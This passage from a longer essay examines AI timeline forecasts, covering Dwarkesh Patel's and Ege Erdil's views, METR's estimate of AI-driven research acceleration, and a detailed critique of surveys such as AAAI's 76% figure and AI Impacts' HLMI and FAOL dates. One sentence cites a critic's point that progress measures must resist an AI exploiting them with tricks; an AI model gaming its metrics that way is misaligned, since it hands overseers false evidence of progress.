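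The models' progress in mathematics did most to persuade him. In 2023, he recalled, they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation had offered a million dollars each.

Patel had good reason to be careful with this kind of evidence. In 2023 he asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't be AGI. Sanderson replied that winning gold would be one more benchmark. In *Grant Sanderson*, a follow-up interview in June 2026, Patel acknowledged that Sanderson had been right.

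Patel's new argument requires only that a machine can check the results of AI research, as it can in mathematics. It therefore avoids the old mistake of treating success in mathematics as a sign of general intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful mathematical questions or opening new fields. Patel answers that mathematicians care about understanding, whereas an AI company mostly cares whether a new recipe trains a better model. Working through thousands of possible recipes is therefore worth more to the company than working through conjectures is to mathematics.

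He also relied on a report by METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as a year earlier and that most of the acceleration probably came from its own use of AI. Anthropic also reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Counting from December 2025, his estimate of five to ten years for continual learning would have ended between late 2030 and late 2035. If progress stays twice as fast from November 2026, that range becomes late 2028 to mid-2031. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A speedup of 1.3 times gives a range of 2030 to 2033, and 3 times gives 2028 to 2029. His further claim, that AI might match experts in every field as early as next year, would require progress to keep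 accelerating.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that someone has to define the measure of progress before an AI can improve on it, and that most of the work lies in defining one the AI can't exploit with tricks. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as the error in predicting unseen text or how quickly a system masters a new video game. He also argued that improvements to learning methods tend to spread. Developers first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming, and those models became useful elsewhere. His argument about methods is stronger than his argument about measures, since prediction error alone never showed what a model would be able to do.

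Some of his other evidence is impossible to assess. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes his October conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, in which he described someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months. When Patel asked why, the person claimed to have inside information but couldn't talk about it. The employee may be right, but an outsider can't distinguish such a remark from ordinary enthusiasm.

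### Why Erdil moved less

In April 2025 Erdil told Patel that it would be about 2045 before AI could do everything a remote worker can. He and Tamay Besiroglu had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so he had no commercial reason to sound pessimistic.

The two of them counted AI's large new abilities, which Besiroglu called unlocks. In roughly ten years, AI had mastered complex games, then language, then perhaps abstract reasoning and code. That was about one unlock every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in training compute. To do remote jobs fully, AI might need several more, such as staying coherent over long periods, acting independently and handling images and sound as people do. But they thought computing power could grow only another thousand to ten thousand times before data centres took up a sizeable share of the world's economic output.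 At that rate, scaling might produce one more unlock, and the rest would have to come more slowly.

The count is rough because nobody can say whether reasoning and code are one unlock or two. But it explains how someone could be impressed by every new model and still expect a long wait for AGI.

By November 27, 2026, Erdil was working at Google DeepMind and had debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. They also discussed a rapid feedback loop, in which better AI uses a fixed supply of computing power and data so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil put the chance of this happening over the next three years at 10–20%, because "the evidence we have is not sufficient" for high confidence. Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

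Erdil's estimate had also moved, from 2045 to 2040, although "full automation" may be a harder standard than remote work. In 2025 he had said that AI was still very far from being able to learn and play an unfamiliar game from Steam, an online shop for computer games. Besiroglu said that seeing an AI finish such a game would substantially change his mind. Erdil now expects AI to beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027. If that happens and his median stays at 2040, he must have decided that beating these games is weaker evidence than he and Besiroglu once thought.

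Patel and Erdil had access to largely the same public evidence, but they draw different conclusions because they disagree about what holds research back. Patel thinks much depends on trying ideas and checking the results, which AI can do in enormous quantities. Erdil doubts this can continue for long without more computing power and data. A company doubling its pace while its computing power grew wouldn't settle their disagreement, because the speedup might fade once each new gain needs far more experiments.

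Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* collects other arguments on Erdil's side. Ramez Naam points out that AI can automate only short chunks of research so far, and he expects diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in late 2025, but it measured progress on Anthropic's internal scale, using data that outsiders can't see.

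Their earlier views probably mattered as well. Patel's forecast depended mainly on one bottleneck, so a likely way around it changed his forecast greatly. Erdil expected several bottlenecks, some of them still unknown. If new evidence raises the chance of solving one problem from 40% to 80%, someone who sees no other obstacle moves from 40% to 80% on AGI. Someone who thinks three more problems remain, each with a 60% chance of being solved, moves only from 9% to 17%. Patel would object that an automated researcher should help with all four problems, but Erdil doubts that feedback loop.

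Others changed their forecasts as sharply as Patel. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, moved his date for a superhuman AI researcher from around 2030 to 2027, mainly because of METR. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months. One answer is that the companies profit from being believed, so confirmation by an outside group was new evidence for anyone who had discounted their figures for that reason.

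### Can anyone recognise a breakthrough?

A critic of the middle position can object that "breakthrough" has no clear meaning. Any system that becomes AGI will differ in some way from the models of 2026, and Hassabis could call that difference a breakthrough while Amodei called the same difference engineering.

The history of the field strongly supports this objection. In the 2025 interview, Patel suggested that reasoning had been easy to add, because it took only about 1% more computing power than the existing model. Besiroglu replied that it looked easy only in hindsight. In 2015 nobody had the tens of thousands of processors, the trillions of tokens of text or the base model that let the last step take so little computing power. They agreed on what had happened but disagreed about whether reasoning was a small addition or a major new ability.

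Even the transformer, the obvious candidate for a real breakthrough, used an existing idea. Researchers had identified attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens matter, before the transformer was published in 2017. Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years sooner. Patel also helped to fund a comparison of data sets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gain from data came from improved filtering and synthetic text, which few people would call a breakthrough.

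Continual learning could arrive just as gradually. In 2025, Patel expected companies to release a broken early version long before a good one. In Kokotajlo's scenario, developers retrain a model every week, and later every day, on the work it has done. Amodei could call this a known method, while Hassabis could call it a breakthrough.

The objection is weaker against a claim about what a system will be able to do. The test Patel described in 2025 is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. A system can pass or fail that test regardless of what anyone calls the method. Hassabis's forecast would also be wrong if 2029 ended without a machine that has the full range of human cognitive abilities, whatever counts as a breakthrough.

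Even a test of ability needs exact terms, because different versions can pose very different problems. Hassabis proposes an "Einstein Test", which Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes as training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. In Exame's version, the system gets knowledge up to 1901 and has to make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Patel suggested a similar test with text that stops at 1700. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, while a system trained only on text up to 1700 would lack even the curved geometry that general relativity uses.

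A test of ability still can't show whether the final step was a breakthrough. To judge that, Hassabis too would need a dated list of known methods. Suppose the list included written notes and longer prompts, and an LLM with fixed parameters then passed Patel's editor test using only those. Hassabis would have been wrong about continual learning, even if AGI arrived on the date he gave.

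## Surveys that ask whether current methods are enough

The meaning of a survey percentage depends on the exact wording of the question and on who chose to answer. Readers can't ask hundreds of respondents what they meant, the way an interviewer can ask Demis Hassabis what he means by a breakthrough. The best-known percentage in this debate, that 76% of AI researchers doubt scaling will produce AGI, comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, and many people who quote it overstate it.

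### The question AAAI put to its community

AAAI (2025) brought together 24 experienced researchers under Francesca Rossi, then its president, for a report on the future of AI research. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 themes, including AGI (listed in Smith, 2025). AAAI also surveyed its wider community, and 475 people responded. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About 20% were students, and just over half were in North America.

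Respondents rated how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely."

Taken literally, "current AI approaches" covers everything AAAI's community works on, including language models, robot control and programs that solve logic problems. But few people propose to reach AGI by scaling up logic solvers, so most respondents were probably thinking of LLMs and similar networks. It is harder to guess whether they counted reinforcement learning for reasoning as a current approach, because OpenAI released o1 while the panel was at work and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025.

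The words "scaling up" matter more. Someone who expects LLMs to become AGI once developers add continual learning could still answer "very unlikely", because adding a new way of learning isn't scaling up. Hassabis and LeCun could have given the same answer, although Hassabis gave AGI even odds within the decade and LeCun wants to build something else. The 76% is therefore evidence that respondents doubt the first route to AGI, scaling alone. It is weak evidence of their views on extending LLMs by known methods, and no evidence of their views on using LLMs as components. The phrase also sets no deadline, so respondents could have been thinking of the next ten years or the next hundred.

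In a related question, AAAI asked whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence. Jones reports in *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence* that the vast majority said no. Some of those answers surely support Gary Marcus, but an optimist who counts tools among the known methods could also have said no, because an agent that checks its proofs in Lean is more than a neural network.

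Respondents to the questions on reasoning estimated how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and logic. AAAI reports that 61.8% said at least half and 38.2% said a quarter or less. It is unclear what "half" means here. Claude Code, for example, is mostly conventional software by lines of code, but the language model supplies nearly all its knowledge of the world. Two respondents who imagined the same system could therefore have given very different percentages.

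The answers on factual accuracy give a better idea of what AAAI's respondents wanted. Among them, 73% rated research into new neural-network designs important or very important, and 70% said the same of research into external fact-checking tools. If the same people answered both parts, at least 43% gave both that rating. Support for new designs suggests that respondents think today's networks need a redesign, while fact-checking tools extend those networks by a method that already exists. Many respondents evidently saw no need to choose between the two, but they could not show this when answering a question about "scaling up".

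### Most respondents skipped most themes

Respondents chose which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, which concerns machines with physical bodies. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter overseen by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, reports that 36% chose its theme.

For two other themes, we can work out the number of respondents from the decimals in the percentages. On AI agents, AAAI reports figures such as 29.34%, 54.49% and 68.86%, which correspond to 49, 91 and 115 people out of 167. Most of the figures on ethics and safety fit a total of 160. About a third of the sample therefore answered the questions on each theme.

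The 76% is a share of only the people who took the AGI theme. If 40% of the 475 respondents did so, that would be 190 people, of whom about 144 doubted scaling, or 30% of the whole sample. The other 285 would have expressed no view. The true share of doubters in the whole sample could then be anywhere from 30%, if none of those 285 shared the doubt, to 90%, if all of them did.

More generally, if a fraction r of the sample answered, the share of the whole sample that doubts scaling must lie between

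0.76 × r and 1 − 0.24 × r

| Share of the 475 who answered | Lowest possible share of doubters | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 31%, as for embodied AI | 24% | 93% |
| 40% | 30% | 90% |
| 55%, as for reasoning | 42% | 87% |
| 100% | 76% | 76% |

About two-thirds of the sample would have had to answer before the doubters among them made up a majority of all 475 by themselves.

The extremes are unrealistic, because they assume that everyone who skipped the theme held the same opinion. With 40% answering, doubters would lose their overall majority only if fewer than about 33% of the skippers doubted scaling, compared with 76% of those who answered. That would be a surprisingly large gap between members of the same society. So a majority of the 475 probably did doubt scaling, but the real share could easily have been 60% or 85%.

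Because those 190 people selected themselves, it would be misleading to quote the margin of error of about 6 percentage points that a random sample would have.

The selection could have pushed the result either way. People seem to have picked subjects close to their own work, since 79% of those who took the reasoning theme called it relevant to their research. The AGI theme may have attracted people who hope to build AGI, in which case 76% could understate the doubt in the wider sample, but it may equally have attracted people tired of hearing about AGI. On another AGI question, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This suggests that enthusiasts didn't dominate, but it is weak evidence because few people would admit to preferring an unacceptable balance.

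AAAI warns readers about this self-selection in both its embodied AI chapter and its perception chapter, but most accounts of the 76% leave the warning out.

People had also selected themselves earlier, by deciding whether to take part at all. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger survey with the same problem. In summer 2024, the researchers emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. About 7.6% started the questionnaire, and the final data set contains 4,260 responses, roughly 4% of those invited, so even a large sample can miss most of the field.

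AI Impacts, a group that runs large surveys about when AI will reach various milestones, shows most questions to a random 5–50% of its respondents rather than letting them choose which to answer. Its *FAQ* reports that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The people who answer a question are therefore a fair sample of everyone who took the survey, though not necessarily of everyone in the field. If AAAI had assigned its questions this way, 190 answers would have been plenty.

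### What a tick beside "unlikely" leaves out

Even with a perfect sample, we would not know how unlikely these researchers thought it was. People use "unlikely" so differently that a researcher who gives scaling a 5% chance and one who gives it 35% could both choose that answer.

The difference is large enough to change what the survey means. Suppose the 24% who didn't choose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" all thought scaling had a 60% chance. If the doubters all meant 5%, the average estimate is

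0.76 × 5% + 0.24 × 60% = 18%

If they all meant 35%, it is 41%. A company deciding whether to build a data centre, or a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI, might well act differently on those two numbers, but both would appear in a headline as "76% of researchers".

A scale of this kind also exaggerates small differences of opinion. If every researcher put the chance at 45%, all of them might tick "unlikely", but if they all put it at 55%, perhaps none would. A much larger shift, from 35% to 5%, might not show up at all. Adding "unlikely" and "very unlikely" together loses more detail, because the total doesn't show how many people chose each answer.

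On the AGI question, 76% were against, but the other 24% were not necessarily in favour. Some of them may have been undecided, like the 17% who neither agreed nor disagreed when AAAI asked whether a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back research.

Agree-or-disagree statements are also hard to interpret because people can disagree for opposite reasons. In the perception theme, 79% rejected the statement that the current perception of AI capabilities matches reality. In its summary, AAAI takes this to mean that people overestimate AI, and most respondents probably did mean that. But Henry Kautz, who chaired the report's chapter on factual accuracy, would also have had to disagree with the statement, because he told Gizmodo in *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that most of the public, and most scientists, underestimate the best systems.

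The next question in that theme was "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?" The wording assumes that a mismatch exists and does harm, so respondents who saw no harm had to reject the premise to say so. AAAI reports that 90% agreed the mismatch was hindering research. That figure combines the 74% who said hype was steering the direction of research, the 12% who said theory was suffering and the 4% who said fewer students were interested in academic work. Gizmodo wrongly described the 74% as a share of the 90%, when it is a share of all respondents.

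AAAI's summary also contains an error. It reports 59% support for a public record of predictions about AI, but the 40% who agreed and the 29% who strongly agreed add up to 69%. Neither error affects the AGI result, but they show why it is worth checking a percentage against the original question before relying on it.

### From "current AI approaches" to "dead end"

Journalists changed the finding in several ways, often in the headline. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* keeps AAAI's phrase "current artificial intelligence approaches" in the article but replaces it with "language models" in the title. This turns doubt about scaling into doubt about LLMs themselves. The substitution is understandable, since LLMs were the approach companies were scaling.

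Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* goes further. Its second paragraph says that 76% of all 475 researchers are doubtful about scaling up large language models. This changes both the survey question and the number of people who answered it. The next paragraph says that most of them believe technology companies "have arrived at a dead end". The headline puts "dead end" in quotation marks, although none of the researchers quoted in the article uses the phrase.

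Calling LLMs a "dead end" implies that researchers must abandon them and try another approach, a claim the survey never tested. A researcher who thinks LLMs need a better memory believes they can still lead to AGI once improved. The article describes reasoning models as an exciting way forward, which fits the idea of improving LLMs better than that of abandoning them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped to organise the report, did criticise the models themselves in comments to Live Science. He said that training produces large circuits through which information flows in one direction. In his view, such a circuit has to be enormous to represent a concept even approximately, so it needs vast amounts of data and still has gaps. As evidence, he pointed out that ordinary players can easily beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. This is a strong argument against the design,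 but it applies better to a single pass through a network than to a reasoning model, which feeds its own output back in thousands of times. We also don't know how many of the 76% shared Russell's view.

Other evidence in the article was soon out of date. Live Science wrote that bottlenecks had caused OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 "to never appear", but OpenAI released it that August.

Gizmodo kept the phrase "current approaches" but wrote that scaling them "will not be sufficient", which turns a judgement of probability into a flat prediction. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, described the question accurately, but under a headline about a "Dead End". According to the headline of Ticong (2025), *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, 76% of researchers call AGI itself an "Unrealistic Goal", although the article's opening sentences restore the condition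 about current approaches.

Other answers seem at odds with that headline. The Decoder reports that 82% thought potential AGI systems from private companies should be under public control, and that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. These answers look more like those of people who take AGI seriously, though people can also hold views about controlling something they never expect to see. Nor did the panel sound discouraged. The embodied AI chapter found "no intrinsic obstacles" to building machines that match people in the physical world, and raised the possibility that researchers might already have most of the building blocks.

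The version in Fortune (2025) is closer to the original. It carries the AFP story with Yann LeCun's remark about "just scaling up LLMs", and adds that a majority of academics in the field appear to agree with him. The survey and the statement match fairly well because both are about scaling, although about a third of the sample did not work mainly in academia. But the 76% can't be taken as support for LeCun's broader view that developers should abandon this kind of model, because AAAI didn't ask about that.

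A year after the survey, O'Donovan and colleagues repeated the 76% figure with the correct wording but didn't mention that respondents chose their themes. They were not careless readers, since they criticise other surveys of AI researchers for poor design or small samples. The caveat is easy to miss because it appears in separate chapters of a long report, while the percentage fits in a sentence.

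A more accurate headline would have been "Most AAAI respondents who answered questions on AGI doubt that scaling alone will produce it". Nearly all the changes made the researchers sound more sceptical. The phrase "dead end" attracts more readers, but the 76% figure also makes the mistake easy, because readers naturally assume that a large majority holds a strong opinion when it may hold a mild one.

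### Researchers who deny that LLMs are intelligent

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked directly about systems based on LLMs. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they collected 303 complete and 86 partial responses from researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields. They recruited through social media, mailing lists and research groups they knew, so the respondents were also self-selected, and most worked in academia.

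When asked whether current LLM-based systems are intelligent, 29% of respondents agreed and 71% disagreed. The scale had four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and no undecided option. For future systems "based on a similar technology", disagreement fell to 60%, and strong disagreement fell from 31% to 16%.

Those figures imply that agreement rose from 29% to 40% and mild disagreement from 40% to 44%. Some people moved all the way to agreement, while others only softened their disagreement. Strong disagreement fell by about half when the question was about what LLMs might become instead of what they were. A majority still disagreed, but a reader who saw only the first result would think researchers were more certain about the future than they are.

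"Similar technology" is as vague as "current approaches". One respondent may have imagined a larger GPT-4, and another a system that combined a transformer with a new kind of memory. The team didn't ask about AGI either, and a respondent could call an LLM intelligent without expecting it to become AGI, or the reverse.

The survey is more informative about what researchers mean by intelligence. The team reduced a published list of 72 definitions to ten criteria. Respondents marked the criteria that mattered to them and the ones they thought current systems lacked.

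| Criterion | Important to intelligence | Lacking in current LLM systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Solving familiar problems | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Having a physical body | 23% | 53% |

Although 71% denied that the systems were intelligent, no more than 59% said that any given criterion was absent. Højer and colleagues suggest that researchers hesitate to say definitively what the systems can't do. The doubters may also disagree about what is missing, as LeCun and Sutton do. Over half said that LLMs lack a body, but fewer than a quarter thought this mattered.

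The team found no significant differences between research fields in which criteria people chose, and hardly any between career stages. Postdoctoral researchers were less likely to choose having a body, and students were less likely to choose interacting with an environment. But views on whether current LLMs are intelligent did differ by career stage. If junior and senior researchers mean roughly the same thing by "intelligent" and still judge the machines differently, at least part of their disagreement is about the machines. That part would remain if they had to argue without using the word, which is David Chalmers's test for whether a dispute is more than verbal.

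The 16.2% of respondents who said they aimed to build intelligent systems were also more likely than the others to call existing systems intelligent. They may know such systems better, they may have chosen the work because they already believed in it, or hope may influence their judgement. The survey can't separate these explanations, but its results suggest that a sample with more people from AI companies would give a different percentage.

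Many of the people who dropped out answered the opening questions about themselves but stopped when the questions about intelligence began. The team considers this a finding in itself, because even researchers interested enough to volunteer may find it hard to say what they mean by intelligence. Some probably just lost patience. But if the difficulty of defining intelligence drove others away, the final percentages leave out some of the people most likely to say that the question has no clear answer.

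Like AAAI's respondents, these researchers were judging the technology of a particular time. Most answered before R1 came out, and all answered before LLM-based systems proved major open conjectures or matched people's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3. Kautz told Gizmodo in 2025 that perceptions of AI, including those of AI researchers, trail the technology by a year or two. If he was right, some respondents were judging the models of 2023.

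O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, but their respondents answered in June and July 2024, before o1. In December 2026, the opinions in these surveys are best described in the past tense. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers doubted scaling when the main examples were chatbots, but we can't infer much from them about what the same people think after two years of reasoning models and agents.

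### Guessing what colleagues believe

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. Unlike the other surveys here, it asked respondents to give their own opinion on a series of statements and then predict how many of their colleagues would agree. It received 327 valid responses, according to Højer and colleagues, who modelled parts of their own survey on it.

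One statement was that established techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed. On average, respondents had predicted that 47% would.

The statement is close to the sufficiency claim, but it is about language tasks rather than AGI. It allows for all established techniques and a century of growth in computing power. It is also very demanding, because a researcher who could think of one important exception had reason to disagree. More than half of the respondents agreed with a separate statement that recent large models were significant steps toward AGI. Many of them thought that scaling was making real progress but would not be enough. Hassabis was saying something similar about AGI four years later.

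The 30-point gap between prediction and reality is harder to explain. Believers in scaling may have been louder than everyone else, or had better results to show. Opponents may have overestimated how many people disagreed with them. The wording could also explain part of the gap, if respondents gave their own view of the strict statement but imagined their colleagues agreeing with a looser one, such as "scaling works well".

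Whatever the cause, specialists guessing about their own field overestimated support for scaling nearly threefold. Three years later, Gizmodo called AAAI's 76% a "surprising majority", so the same impression seems to have persisted outside the field. An expert's claim that most researchers believe in scaling, or that hardly any do, is therefore weak evidence of what other researchers think unless it rests on a count.

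## Surveys that ask when

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask when machines will match people, but they don't name a technology. Someone who answers "2040" may have in mind an LLM, one of Yann LeCun's world models or a design that nobody has thought of yet. People still often cite the answers in arguments about LLMs. LLMs have been the most prominent kind of AI since ChatGPT, so when the expected date moves closer, it looks like a sign of confidence in them.

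*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the median expert surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040–2050. Those experts could hardly have been thinking of LLMs, since the transformer was still years away. A far larger survey in 2023, after ChatGPT, produced a date of 2047. The surveys defined machine intelligence differently, so the match is partly luck, but experts can evidently name much the same year with very different machines in mind.

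Anyone who expects AGI within two years presumably expects it to come from something like today's LLMs, because there is little time to invent a different system and scale it up. This inference weakens quickly for later dates. The transformer was only six years old in 2023, and a forecast of 2047 left time for several more inventions of similar importance.

A late date is even less informative. It may come from someone who thinks LLMs are close to their limit, or from someone who expects them to do all office work by 2030 but thinks robot surgeons will take until 2060. If the question covers every human task, both will give a late date.

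In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers both when AGI would arrive and how. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Together that is 66%, or 68 people. But 52.4%, or 54 people, said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 people were in both groups, since 68 plus 54 is 19 more than 103. Like Demis Hassabis, most of these 19 presumably expect the breakthrough soon. The sample is small, but some researchers in it gave an early date for AGI without endorsing current methods.

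### The 2023 survey

The 2047 date comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes two survey questions about when machines will outperform people at everything.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people do. Both definitions include instructions to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

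These standards are demanding because they cover physical work, which OpenAI's charter might not, and because they aren't met if people remain better at even a few tasks. But they allow any number of machines of any design, so HLMI could consist of an LLM for office work and a different kind of system for plumbing.

The HLMI date comes from 1,714 people's answers and the FAOL date from 774 people's. AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so a large difference between the two groups' answers must come mostly from the questions.

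Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged all the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

News reports often call such dates medians, but they come from averaging respondents' probabilities, not from taking the date of the respondent in the middle. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the average for 2040 is 50%, although neither thinks the chances are even.

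### Sixty-nine years between tasks and jobs

The gap between 2047 and 2116 is very hard to justify. A shop assistant's job consists of tasks such as advising customers, taking payments and arranging stock, and coordinating these is also a task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the job. So the chance of FAOL by 2047 should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by then, which was 50%. But the people who saw the FAOL question didn't reach 50% until 2116.

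Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and write that they don't know the cause. They say that if both terms refer to the same event, the difference is a framing effect, meaning that it comes from how the question is phrased. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list several more specific possible explanations.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so people who saw the FAOL question may have allowed for wars and other disasters. This can explain some of the 69-year gap, but respondents would have to be extraordinarily pessimistic for it to explain most of it.

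The FAOL question also came at the end of a series. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just named such a job probably made them more cautious about all jobs. People asked about "every task", by contrast, may think of ordinary tasks and forget the awkward ones.

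After testing the questions on volunteers, the team also suspected that people think of physical work when they hear "occupations" but not when they hear "tasks". The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated don't fit this very well. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. If respondents had seen physical skill as the main obstacle, they would probably have named more manual trades and fewer computing jobs.

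The last possibility is that respondents thought FAOL required companies to actually replace their workers, even though the question told them to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes this mistake when it describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists can misread the definition while writing a report, survey respondents can too.

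Not everyone agrees that the two dates conflict. In an online exchange about a different survey, one forecasting researcher said it was reasonable to dispute whether tasks and occupations are the same thing. Zvi Mowshowitz was less forgiving in *AI Impacts Survey*, where he called that survey "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

The forecasts contain at least one more apparent contradiction. Respondents also estimated when AI could do 39 specific tasks, including solving long-standing mathematical problems such as a Millennium Prize problem. They gave AI an even chance of doing that within 27 years, three years later than their forecast for machines being able to do everything. (An AI system did it in 2026.) Perhaps respondents didn't count a problem that no human had solved as one of the tasks of "human workers". More likely, different people answered different questions quickly,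 and nobody checked one forecast against another.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis also from AI Impacts, recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations. That seems sensible if both roughly measure the same opinion. At present, a writer can cite the same paper for 2047 to make AGI sound close or for 2116 to make it sound remote.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

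The survey contained another experiment on wording. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% or 90%, while the other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 or 50 years.

The people who supplied years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, while those who supplied probabilities reached it after 34, in 2057. A person with a settled opinion would describe the same curve either way, but the form of the question moved the date by 17 years. It had also affected answers in 2016 and 2022. The team doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight, and the published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

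The format of an answer can matter far more than this when the probabilities are tiny. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. Those who gave it as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, had a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Forecasts of AGI involve larger probabilities, which people have better intuitions about, and the format affects those answers much less.

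Framing makes any single date unreliable, but it matters less for comparisons over time if the wording stays the same. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016. The date for HLMI moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, in little more than a year. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues and the 2022 survey on two, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to the rest, so the change in opinion looks real. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that both groups combined had given in 2022.

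It is less clear what changed their minds. The shift may be a response to LLMs, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. But forecasts for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved further away. Respondents' optimism about AI in general apparently grew much more than their optimism about the particular things it would have to do.

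AI Impacts ran a newer wave of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
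| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has shrunk since 2022 but is still implausibly large. The predicted wait for HLMI has also fallen by 27 years in eight years, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

The last two waves both predate R1 and the agents that followed, so neither shows what researchers think now. The team also thinks the newest wave has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. AI Impacts found in 2023 that people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than others to respond, and that those who did respond expected HLMI about 11 years sooner. Both imbalances probably make the published dates somewhat later than the whole field would give.

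### What 23% meant

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey avoids the problem of old data by asking new questions every month. Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and colleagues describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025). The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The institute also puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests.

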